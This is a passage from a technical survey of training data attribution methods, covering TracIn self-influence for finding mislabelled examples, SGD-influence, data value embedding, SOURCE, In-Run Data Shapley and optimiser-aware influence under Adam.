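Mucsányi and colleagues explain that when an example is unlike any other, only training on that example lowers its loss. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$. Nine examples have the correct label 1 and one has the wrong label −1. At $w = 0$, all ten gradients have a length of 1, so the wrong label doesn't stand out. Training moves the weight to 0.8, where the squared gradient is 0.04 for a correct example and 3.24 for the wrong one, 81 times as large.

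A correctly labelled photo of a rare cat breed scores high for the same reason, so self-influence, like the other difficulty scores, can't distinguish it from a mislabelled photo.

Mislabelled examples can have low self-influence when their labels are wrong in a consistent way. If an annotation program labels every ostrich as a mammal, the network can learn this as a rule, and each ostrich then has a small gradient.

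One result from Garima and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They trained a network to predict California house prices and found high self-influence in densely populated areas and low self-influence in sparsely populated ones. A house with few neighbours should have less support from other examples, so we would expect the opposite. Larger price differences between neighbours in cities may explain the result, but Garima and colleagues didn't test this.

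### The 2020 test on CIFAR-10

To test whether self-influence finds wrong labels, Garima and colleagues first trained a network on correct CIFAR-10 labels. They then took 10 per cent of the training images and changed each label to the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability. This produces more plausible mistakes, such as a cat labelled "dog", than random relabelling does. They trained a ResNet-56 on the altered data and ranked the images by self-influence.

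The first 20 per cent of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. The same share of the rankings from influence functions and representer points contained less than half. The representer point method retrains the last layer and then writes each logit as a weighted sum over the training examples. A person who inspected the top 10,000 images in the TracInCP ranking would therefore find over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, along with nearly 6,000 correct ones. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods.

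All three methods used only the last layer, which probably made the comparison less informative about influence. By the end of training, the network had memorised 99.6 per cent of the altered labels. Influence functions and representer points used only this final network, while TracInCP also used checkpoints from before the network had memorised so many. Its lead may come largely from those earlier checkpoints. Summing the ordinary loss over the same checkpoints would have tested this, but Garima and colleagues compared TracInCP only with the two other influence methods.

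In the same test on MNIST, using all layers, TracIn again found wrong labels faster than the other two methods. The version of TracIn that follows every training step did slightly better than the version that uses checkpoints.

Later comparisons on small image datasets found smaller gaps between methods. *f-INE* reports that influence functions were about 4 per cent behind TracIn on average when 20 per cent of MNIST labels were wrong. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports that all the methods it tested performed similarly on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped.

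### When early memorisation hides errors

If a network memorises a wrong label before the first checkpoint, the example's gradient may be small at every checkpoint. Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, suggest that this happened when they compared TracIn with their complexity-gap score, which needs no training.

Their score starts from a matrix $H^\infty$ of similarities between inputs, taken from the theory of very wide two-layer networks. For a vector of labels $y$, the quantity $y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1} y$ limits how far such a network's weights have to move to fit the data. The complexity gap of example $i$ is the amount by which this quantity falls when the example is removed:

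$$\mathrm{CG}(i) = y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1} y - y_{-i}^\top (H_{-i}^\infty)^{-1} y_{-i}$$

An image that resembles other classes more than its own tends to have a large gap.

Ki and colleagues randomly changed 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photos of clothing. TracIn found the errors faster than the complexity gap did on CIFAR-100, but more slowly on Fashion-MNIST. Their TracIn checkpoints started at epoch 20, and they think the network had already memorised some of the wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST, the simpler dataset, by then. Using an earlier checkpoint would have tested this explanation directly.

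The term in the complexity-gap formula that contains the example's own label also provides a natural cut-off at zero, which a self-influence ranking lacks. On Fashion-MNIST, this term was positive for 98 per cent of the wrong labels and only 7 per cent of the correct ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 71 and 21 per cent, so the cut-off is much less reliable for these more complex images.

### Filtering text by self-influence

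*Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) tested self-influence on language data. The researchers first checked its stability by training the same model twice with different starting weights, batch sizes and data orders. For a model that answers questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the two TracIn rankings from the last layers had a Spearman correlation of 0.95, and their top tenths shared 87 per cent of the examples. For a translation model, the correlation was 0.90 and the overlap 65 per cent. An earlier study they cite found correlations below 0.07 for influence between different examples.

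Changing the model made the rankings much less stable. When computed with influence functions on the last layers, the rankings had a correlation of 0.93 between two runs of the same question-answering model, but only 0.43 between that model and a larger version. A list of suspicious examples from a small model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

Filtering worked very well on Paracrawl, a set of 100 million German and English sentence pairs collected from the web, most of them of poor quality. Keeping only the 10 per cent with the lowest self-influence raised the BLEU translation score from 21.36 to 30.45 with influence functions and to 27.87 with one-checkpoint TracIn. The model used to compute self-influence was trained on cleaner data, so it hadn't memorised Paracrawl's errors.

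Filtering slightly hurt performance on cleaner data. Removing the top 10 per cent of Natural Questions lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 63.97 to 63.06. But when the test questions came from a different dataset, removing the top 5 per cent raised F1 from 20.55 to 23.52. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set from the same source shares the training set's noise patterns, so a model can benefit from learning them.

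They also found that planted and natural errors ended up in different parts of the ranking. When they shuffled 10 per cent of the labels in Natural Questions, the top 20 per cent of the ranking contained only 29 per cent of the shuffled examples, but the top 30 per cent contained 94 per cent. Experts had checked 205 of the original examples, and none of the mislabelled ones were in the top 20 per cent. Most had low or middling scores. Many questions in this dataset correctly have no answer, so when an annotator misses an answer, the resulting example may resemble a correctly labelled one.

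Bejan and colleagues got better results by letting an algorithm choose, during training, among groups of examples with similar self-influence. The method reached 31.38 BLEU on Paracrawl with 25 groups. On Natural Questions, it reached an F1 of 64.33 with ten groups, slightly higher than ordinary training on all the data achieved. It avoids a fixed cut-off and keeps unusual examples available if the model still learns from them.

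### Other influence signals

Influence on other examples can also be used to search for errors. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compares self-influence with three signals based on a training example's effect on each example in a clean validation set. Marginal influence adds up these effects, and average absolute influence averages their absolute values. GD-class adds them up separately for each class and keeps the lowest total.

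They computed all four with last-layer TracIn on three image datasets and three tabular datasets, using a tenth of each and repeating every experiment five times. In the main tests, they planted faults in 10 per cent of the training examples. Self-influence was best at finding labels changed uniformly at random. It did worse as the share of wrong labels fell towards 1 per cent, and much worse when the errors affected only one class. Marginal influence did worst, because positive and negative effects cancelled each other out.

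None of the signals reliably found anomalies that weren't ordinary labelling errors. When Myrtakis and colleagues added a group of clothing photos to CIFAR-10 under one of its class names, the network learned to classify them with 100 per cent accuracy. The photos resembled each other, so training on each one reinforced the labels of the others, as with the ostriches.

They also made one class rare in each tabular dataset. On the two datasets with more than two classes, F1 for finding the rare examples was close to zero with the full self-influence score, but scores from the first epoch alone found all of them in one dataset and gave an F1 of about 0.6 in the other. The network never learned to classify the rare class, so its gradients might be expected to stay large. Difficult examples from other classes may have scored higher later in training, but the experiment doesn't establish this.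 When the goal is to find rare classes, scores from early epochs are worth checking separately before they are added up.

### Whether gradients add anything to loss or confidence

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compared TracIn with confident learning, which uses only predicted probabilities. Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong for each pair of true and given classes, then flags that number of examples, choosing those with the lowest confidence. The study used the same pretrained vision transformer for both methods and computed TracIn from the last layer's gradients at five checkpoints. The table gives F1 scores for detecting wrong labels.

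| Type of wrong label | CIFAR-10: TracIn | CIFAR-10: confident learning | CIFAR-100: TracIn | CIFAR-100: confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class, 60% | 0.970 | 0.765 | 0.908 | 0.732 |
| One fixed wrong class, 30% | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.715 | 0.753 |
| A model's top wrong class, 10% | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.618 | 0.576 |
| Labels from one human annotator | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.774 | 0.744 |

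TracIn won six of the eight comparisons, including both with human labels, so it can find at least some kinds of human error. It took 10 hours of GPU time compared with 40. But TracIn only ranks images, so Srikanth and colleagues used confident learning to decide how many to flag. This number happened to be close to ideal, and F1 fell considerably when they set the cut-off much higher or lower. A logistic regression on features from the pretrained model, combined with confident learning, took only two hours. It did far better than TracIn on CIFAR-100 with fixed wrong classes, at 0.851, but worse on human labels.

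The comparison also doesn't show how much of TracIn's performance came from gradients and how much from training history. TracIn used errors from five checkpoints, while confident learning used predictions from trained models, so summing each example's loss over training might have worked as well as TracIn.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, included an even simpler baseline, which flags every example whose label differs from the model's prediction. They changed labels in a set of Java programs sorted into 250 classes and also used code whose security labels other researchers had checked by hand. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code:

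| Method | 10% random labels | 50% random labels | 40% labels moved to the next class | Hand-checked security labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.5 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 52.2 |
| Confident learning | 97.3 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 80.0 |
| Prediction differs from label | 93.9 | 98.4 | 88.4 | 75.0 |

TracIn did best when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong in a consistent way, but worst on the natural errors. The hand-checked set had only 60 training examples, 11 of them mislabelled. TracIn flagged 12 examples and was right about six, while the simple baseline flagged 13 and was right about nine. A few examples could reverse this result, although TracIn with the same cut-off also came last on the three other networks.

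Wang and colleagues compared TracIn self-influence with the loss as indicators of quality in written summaries of code. Six software engineering researchers rated the quality of 100 summaries. Low-quality summaries tended to have higher losses, and this relation was statistically significant for both models tested. Self-influence had no significant correlation with quality. Both scores were low for one useless summary about a database table, probably because the same wording was common in the training data.

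*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than the size of the loss, but the experiment on summaries suggests that loss can be more useful in practice. In the wider benchmark by Seedat and colleagues, confidence-based scores also did better overall than gradient-based ones. Gradient length depends on the size of an example's features as well as on its error, and mislabelled examples don't necessarily have larger features. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) similarly objects that some mislabelled examples have shorter gradients than correct ones and so are missed. It proposes training the network further on an example and measuring the change in loss. For one small step, however, that change is the learning rate times the squared gradient length, so any improvement must come from larger updates.

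If losses from several epochs are available, it makes sense to try ranking examples by their summed loss before computing any gradients. Self-influence may still find errors that the loss misses, particularly when many labels are wrong in the same way, but confirming this requires comparing the two rankings on a hand-checked sample of the same data.

### Why this test doesn't validate influence between examples

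Researchers often evaluate influence methods by using them to find mislabelled examples, because they know which labels they changed and don't have to retrain thousands of networks. But for TracIn, this test checks only the lengths of gradients, while influence between different examples also depends on the angles between their gradients.

TracIn self-influence depends on the length of an example's gradient at each checkpoint, but not on its direction. Randomizing the direction of every gradient would therefore not change how many wrong labels TracIn finds, but it would make the lists of proponents and opponents meaningless. For CIFAR-10, the mislabelled-example test uses 50,000 self-influence scores and none of the roughly 2.5 billion scores between different training images. It also can't detect mistakes in the sign of an influence, because TracIn self-influence is never negative.

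Li and colleagues make the test depend partly on other examples. In their experiments with learned layer weights, they divide each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples, using ten examples for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a vision transformer. An example with strong support from others should then score lower. However, the sum measures only the combined size of a few strong influences, not whether the method has picked the right examples.

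A method can be useless for this test and still compare examples well. Cosine similarity, for example, can't find any wrong labels this way, but it did better than TracIn in Isonuma and Titov's test with sets of questions.

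## What TracIn leaves out: later training steps and the optimiser

TracIn measures a training example's effect at the step where it changes the weights. Later steps can erase, preserve or magnify that change, but TracIn doesn't account for this, so an example can score highly even if the finished network would be almost identical without it. The formula also assumes plain SGD, whereas most language model developers use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the update for each weight.

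### Leaving an example out of one step

To find out how much of the change survives, one can repeat the run with a single alteration. The repeat starts from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves example $z$ out of step $s$. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is the difference this makes to the final loss on a test example:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z, z') = \ell(w'_T, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

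Here $w_T$ and $w'_T$ are the final weights of the original run and the repeat, respectively. A positive value means that using $z$ at step $s$ lowered the final test loss.

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced the idea, but its version leaves $z$ out of every step that would have used it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defined the effect for a single step. Because the two runs share their starting weights and batches, the comparison avoids most of the random variation that obscures ordinary leave-one-out effects. But the result describes only one run, and the same text can have different effects at step 100 and step 10,000.

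### SGD-influence

Repeating the run for every example would take far too long, so Hara and colleagues estimate the effect. Let $\delta_t = w'_t - w_t$ be the gap between the two runs. Leaving $z$ out of a batch of $b$ examples removes its share of the update, which opens a gap of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla_w \ell(w_s, z)$$

After that, both runs use the same batches but compute the gradients at slightly different weights. If the gap is small, the two batch gradients differ by about $H_t\,\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by a matrix:

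$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Multiplying these matrices together and taking the dot product with the final test gradient gives SGD-influence:

$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\;\nabla_w \ell(w_T, z')^{\top}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;\nabla_w \ell(w_s, z)$$

For the same step, TracIn uses the term $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla_w \ell(w_s, z')\cdot\nabla_w \ell(w_s, z)$. This omits the whole product and evaluates the test gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end of training.

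With a single weight, each matrix is a number. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, each later step multiplies the gap by 0.9. After fifty steps only about 0.5 per cent of the gap remains, but TracIn still counts the original change in full.

In the two-step run on examples A and B, training on A moved the weight from 0 to 0.2, and training on B moved it back to 0.08, where the test gradient is −1.92. The step on B keeps 90 per cent of the weight difference caused by training on A, so the SGD-influence of A is 0.1 × (−1.92) × 0.9 × (−2) = 0.346. Removing A raises the test loss by 0.362, so SGD-influence is closer than first-order TracIn, which gives 0.40. The remaining error in SGD-influence comes from the curvature of the test loss.

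When that model kept alternating between A and B, A's TracIn score grew past 200. Its SGD-influence, summed over all its uses, settled at about 1.18, well below the true leave-one-out effect of 3.25. Each single-step estimate gives the effect of removing one of A's steps while keeping the others, which partly make up for the missing one, whereas leaving A out of the whole run removes them all. The error is large here because A is half of the training data, and it would usually be much smaller for one example among thousands.

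With many weights, the effect of later steps depends on the direction of the push. They quickly erase a push in a direction where the loss curves sharply upwards, but hardly change one where the loss is flat. Where the loss curves downwards, they magnify the push. If the learning rate times the curvature is −0.1, the push grows about 117-fold in fifty steps, so TracIn can also underestimate an example's influence.

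Much like deletion, SGD-influence also gives little credit to an example that is duplicated later in training, because training on the later copy makes up for most of the effect of removing the first. Someone who wants both copies to share the credit may therefore still prefer TracIn.

### Retracing a run backwards

Hara and colleagues calculate the scores backwards from the end of the run. They first set $u$ to the final test gradient. At each step they score every example in the batch by $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u \cdot g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient, and then replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. They compute the product $H_t u$ directly, without building the Hessian $H_t$.

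The main obstacle is storage, because the method needs the weights from every step. For a model with a billion weights trained for 100,000 steps, storing them takes 400 terabytes at four bytes per weight. The backward calculation also has to start again for each new test example.

To check the estimates, Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, then retrained them with each example left out in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. For logistic regression on three datasets, SGD-influence scored between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, it scored between 0.45 and 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. SGD-influence scored higher in every comparison, but it was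 considerably less accurate for these tiny networks than for logistic regression.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a shortcut that retraces only the last epoch was about as good as the full method at finding harmful images to remove. This is limited evidence for the shortcut. In the main test, the images were removed only from the last of 20 epochs, so the test could hardly show what the shortcut loses by ignoring the first 19.

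### The objection to adding up separate steps

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, object that TracIn models training as a sum of steps. This ignores the order of the steps, which affects the final model. Changing an example's weight in the loss at one step changes the parameters from which every later step starts, and so changes the later updates too. TracIn's estimate of the change in the final parameters includes only the term for the step where the example's weight changed.

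They derive the missing part for SGD. If $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the loss at every step, the final weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dw_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\nabla_w \ell(w_t, z)\;-\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t\,\frac{dw_t}{d\epsilon}$$

TracIn includes only the first sum. The second sum accounts for how earlier changes affect each step, and working it out step by step gives the matrix products in SGD-influence.

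The objection is correct if someone uses TracIn to predict what removing or reweighting an example would do. It doesn't affect Garima and colleagues' lemma that ideal influences add up to the fall in test loss, because the lemma describes only the training run that took place.

All these formulas, including SGD-influence, also assume that the gap between the two runs stays small. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by giving 16 training examples extra weight and continuing training with otherwise identical batches. They used BERT, a language model, on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance between the original and altered model weights grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates.

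Schioppa and colleagues also slightly reduced the weight of individual training examples and compared the resulting changes in test loss with influence scores computed at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps. Since these scores came only from the starting checkpoint, methods that follow the whole training path might remain accurate for longer.

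### Data value embedding

In their work on the order of training data, Wang and colleagues make SGD-influence practical by separating out the part that doesn't depend on the test example. This part, which they call the data value embedding of $z$, is the gradient of $z$ multiplied by the learning rate and by the matrices for all later steps. The influence on any test example is then the dot product of this embedding and the test example's gradient at the end of training, so there is no need to retrace the run for each test example.

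To compute the embeddings, they approximate each Hessian by a sum of products of per-example gradients, $\sum_z g_z g_z^{\top}$. If the learning rate includes the division by batch size, the embedding $e_s(z)$ becomes

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_s(z) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\;\sum_{v \in B_t} \big[g_t(v)\cdot g_s(z)\big]\, e_t(v)$$

where $g_t(v)$ is the gradient of example $v$ at step $t$. The first term is the original push. Every later example subtracts a multiple of its own embedding, and the multiple is larger if its gradient is similar to that of $z$. For example, a text about quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on several others on the subject, but keeps more of it if it is one of the few.

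The calculation runs backwards from the last step and keeps one running matrix for all later steps. Using the squared gradient in place of the curvature can be a rough approximation. In the one-weight model, the true curvature at the step on B is 1, but the squared gradient is 1.44, so the approximation implies that 86 per cent of the gap remains after that step instead of 90.

Wang and colleagues reduce the storage by projecting the gradients and treating each layer separately. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, their method computed embeddings for 668 texts per second using 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory, while an efficient influence function processed 42 texts per second using 63.6 gigabytes. These figures exclude saving the projected gradients, which took about as much memory as the influence function. The gradients have to be saved during training, so anyone who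 wants the embeddings has to plan for them before the run starts.

### Why early and late data matter most

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of each Pythia batch and divided by the learning rate. They found that influence on the final model was very high for a short period at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end.

The late rise fits the one-weight example, since fewer steps remain to erase the push. The early peak looks more surprising. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the large gradients at the start of training, which cause large changes in the weights. Gradients then shrink quickly, so later steps erase less of these changes than they would if gradients stayed large.

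They used the result to decide when careful data selection is worth the computation. They chose batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Doing this only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 helped almost as much as doing it throughout training. Doing it only within less than the first 4 per cent of training gave about half of the full benefit. Because the selection used a different score, these results support the pattern independently of the embeddings.

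The low-influence middle phase can also produce odd rankings. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and looked for the strongest influences on a passage about a military video game, which was also in the training data. After the first epoch, the top result was a passage about the history of war. The exact copy ranked first only after the second and third epochs. They attribute this to the copy appearing during the low-influence phase of the first epoch.

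### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that avoids saving information at every training step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients, curvature and learning rate as roughly constant within each one.

Suppose segment $j$ has $K_j$ steps, an average learning rate $\eta_j$ and an average Hessian $H_j$. The product of its matrices is then approximately $(I - \eta_j H_j)^{K_j}$, which for small steps is close to the matrix exponential

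$$S_j = e^{-\eta_j K_j H_j}$$

The matrix $S_j$ determines how much of an earlier change survives the segment. Training on $z$ during the segment also adds new changes, some of which the segment's remaining steps erase. Adding up what is left gives the total effect of $z$ on the test loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w \ell(w_T, z')^{\top}\sum_{j=1}^{L} S_L \cdots S_{j+1}\,(I - S_j)\,H_j^{-1}\,\bar g_j$$

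where $L$ is the number of segments, $n$ the number of training examples and $\bar g_j$ the average gradient of $z$ in segment $j$.

The factor $(I - S_j)H_j^{-1}$ connects TracIn with influence functions. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it equals $(1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. Over a segment of $K = 100$ steps with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$, a curvature of 1 gives a factor of almost exactly 1, the inverse curvature that an influence function would use. A curvature of 0.001 gives about 9.95, close to the sum of the learning rates, 10, which a plain sum of gradient products, as in TracIn, would use in every direction.

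With only one segment, SOURCE is much like an influence function with a small constant added to the Hessian. People usually tune this constant by hand, but the SOURCE formula suggests setting it to one divided by the sum of the learning rates.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most experiments, which took about six times as much computation as a comparable influence function. They applied SOURCE to models with up to 120 million weights, whereas the largest model they know of that has been used for exact retracing had 300,000. They also considered HyDRA, which saves computation by setting the Hessian to zero, and found that an accurate Hessian was important for good results.

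SOURCE is most useful when training stops early or has several stages. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, then compared each method's scores with the results of retraining on random subsets. TracIn did better than influence functions, which assume that training has converged, and SOURCE did better than both. SOURCE also did well on networks trained on one dataset and then another, where influence functions can't separate the stages.

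SOURCE estimates an average over possible batch orders, so it doesn't require a record of when the run used each example. It therefore can't distinguish between two copies of an example that the network saw at different points in the same segment. Data value embedding can distinguish between them, but it requires a record of the whole run.

### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley-value argument for dividing a training step's effect among the examples in its batch comes from In-Run Data Shapley. The method adds up an example's Shapley values from every step that used the example, so it divides credit within a run instead of predicting the effect of removing the example.

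In their paper on the method, Wang and colleagues give the formula for the second-order score, which includes the curvature of the test loss. With the batch size again included in the learning rate, an example with gradient $g$ gets the following credit for one step:

$$\eta\; g'\cdot g \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g^{\top} H' \sum_{v \in B} g_v$$

Here $g'$ and $H'$ are the gradient and Hessian of the test loss, and $g_v$ is the gradient of example $v$ in the batch. The first term is the same as in TracIn, and the second accounts for similar examples in the same batch. Neither term accounts for what later steps do to the example's effect. If fifty later steps undo that effect, the example still keeps its full score, and the examples in those steps get positive or negative scores for undoing it.

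The method is fast because Wang and colleagues add the test example to each training batch, so the ordinary backward pass provides everything needed for the dot products. For GPT-2, the first-order scores added very little to training time, and the second-order scores roughly doubled it. But the test examples have to be ready before training starts, so the method can't explain a prediction that surprises someone later. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints for such predictions, which brings back the approximations in TracInCP.

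The scores can still help choose data. About 16 per cent of the texts in a subset of the Pile, a large public collection, had negative second-order scores. When Wang and colleagues removed all texts with negative scores and trained again, GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer iterations. Influence functions did only slightly worse in this test.

### Why Adam breaks the derivation

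SGD moves each weight in proportion to the batch gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

At each step, both averages move a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest value. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In practice, Adam corrects the averages for starting at zero. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights a little at each step.

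Suppose a weight's batch gradient at the first step is 4 and one example contributes 3 of it. Removing the example leaves a gradient of 1, which makes the SGD step a quarter as long. Adam instead divides the bias-corrected average of the gradient by the square root of the bias-corrected average of its square. At the first step, this is 4/√16 with the example and 1/√1 without it. Both equal 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate in either case. The removal still affects later steps, because the first step's gradient remains in Adam's averages.

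With Adam, the initial gap is no longer the example's gradient times the learning rate, so the first equation in the derivation of SGD-influence does not hold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for both of their methods and use SGD as an approximation for Adam.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdamW-influence, which accounts for the optimiser's actual updates. It removes a small fraction of the example's gradient from the batch gradient, then tracks how the weights and AdamW's two running averages respond. As with data value embedding, the calculation runs backwards through training and takes time proportional to the number of steps.

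### How much the optimiser matters

Deng and colleagues divide the errors in these methods into three kinds:

- Configuration error arises when the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, for example when it assumes SGD for a model trained with AdamW.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly the assumption that the gap between two runs responds in a straight line to the removal.
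- System error comes from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give exactly the same result each time. It affects real repeats of a run as well, and was comparatively small.

They trained models with AdamW and measured trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects by retraining. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these effects and each method's estimates, at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

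| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
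| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The baseline in these experiments is SGD-influence, computed with the efficient method behind data value embedding. The experiments don't test TracIn, so they don't show how well it would have done, but it has the same mismatch with AdamW and also ignores later steps.

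AdamW-influence was better every time, and on the two language models it raised the correlation by at least 75%. The largest relative gain was sixfold, for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, but the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use.

Correcting only partly for Adam may not improve TracIn. When Schioppa and colleagues rescaled the gradients in TracIn for a BERT model trained with Adam, TracIn's predictions got worse. Their correction didn't track how removing an example changes Adam's running averages.

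Ding and colleagues adapt In-Run Data Shapley to Adam by treating the optimiser's history as fixed at each step. They report a correlation above 0.99 with the true contributions. Those contributions are also defined one step at a time, so they are easier to estimate than an example's effect on the finished model.

Ding and colleagues also estimated ordinary Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. They found a Pearson correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets of values and concluded that an example's value depends on the optimiser. This may well be true, but estimates from retraining are noisy. Comparing two separate sets of SGD estimates would have shown how much of the disagreement came from noise.

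### Learning rate and the number of remaining steps

Even with the right optimiser, the estimates get worse as the learning rate rises, because larger steps move the weights further from the point where the straight-line approximation was accurate. The errors also add up, so estimates are worse for examples that the network saw long before the end of training. Deng and colleagues found that AdamW-influence ranked the examples in each batch almost perfectly for steps very close to the end, at all three learning rates they tried on MNIST.

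TracIn's mismatch with AdamW accounts for a larger share of the total error when the learning rate is low or few steps remain, because the approximation is otherwise accurate. Correcting for the optimiser is therefore most worthwhile for fine-tuning at a low learning rate and for examples near the end of a run. At high learning rates, most of the error remains after the correction.

Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. On MNIST, its Spearman correlation with the actual size of the error in the weights was between 0.83 and 0.89. Deng and colleagues checked the estimate only on small networks, but it could help people decide which individual scores to trust.

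One practical response is to look only a few steps ahead. During training, Deng and colleagues chose examples by predicting each candidate's effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later. Of the four values of $K$ they tested on MNIST, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect, but the prediction accumulates more error.

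### Influence that changes sign during training

An example can help a prediction early in training and harm it later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

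Training on "dog" at first lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, while the network learns to separate mammals from birds, it raises that loss. Lee and colleagues confirmed this reversal by retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout the run. They also removed examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when they removed an example during the stage in which their method gave it the most influence.

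Lee and colleagues measure influence with a Bayesian influence function instead of TracIn. It samples many sets of weights near a checkpoint and calculates how the losses on two examples vary together. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, each example helps the other. They expect the strongest effects when the network is halfway between two stages, since the samples then include weights from both. They also found sudden changes in influence between certain tokens in language models, at points where other research had identified changes in what the models learn.

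Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 when they used In-Run Data Shapley to measure influence on a mathematical text. General web pages helped during the first few iterations, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect.

The choice of checkpoints in TracInCP can determine whether a training example appears as a proponent or an opponent. If the weighted dot product of the training and test gradients is 0.3 at one checkpoint and −0.3 at another, the total is zero, although the training example had a clear effect both times. Looking at each checkpoint's score separately would reveal this. SGD-influence doesn't have quite the same problem because it always uses the final test gradient, but it also won't show that an example was helpful earlier in training.

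### When the model affects its own later data

Replaying a run with the same batches makes sense when the training data are fixed in advance. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that in reinforcement learning and some later stages of language model training, the model's behaviour affects which data it sees next. Removing one example then changes both the weights and the later data.

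Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the payouts. A lucky win on the first machine makes the program choose it more often. A replay without that win keeps the later choices the same, but if the win had really not happened, the program might have tried the second machine and discovered that it pays better. Rege gives an example of this type in which the replayed and real effects have opposite signs.

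Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replaying recorded data can reveal the real effect. Replay can reveal it in some cases, such as when the model influences later data only through its actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the original run had some chance of taking every action the altered model might take. Otherwise, measuring the effect requires running the altered model and collecting new data.

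## Testing influence scores against retraining on other subsets

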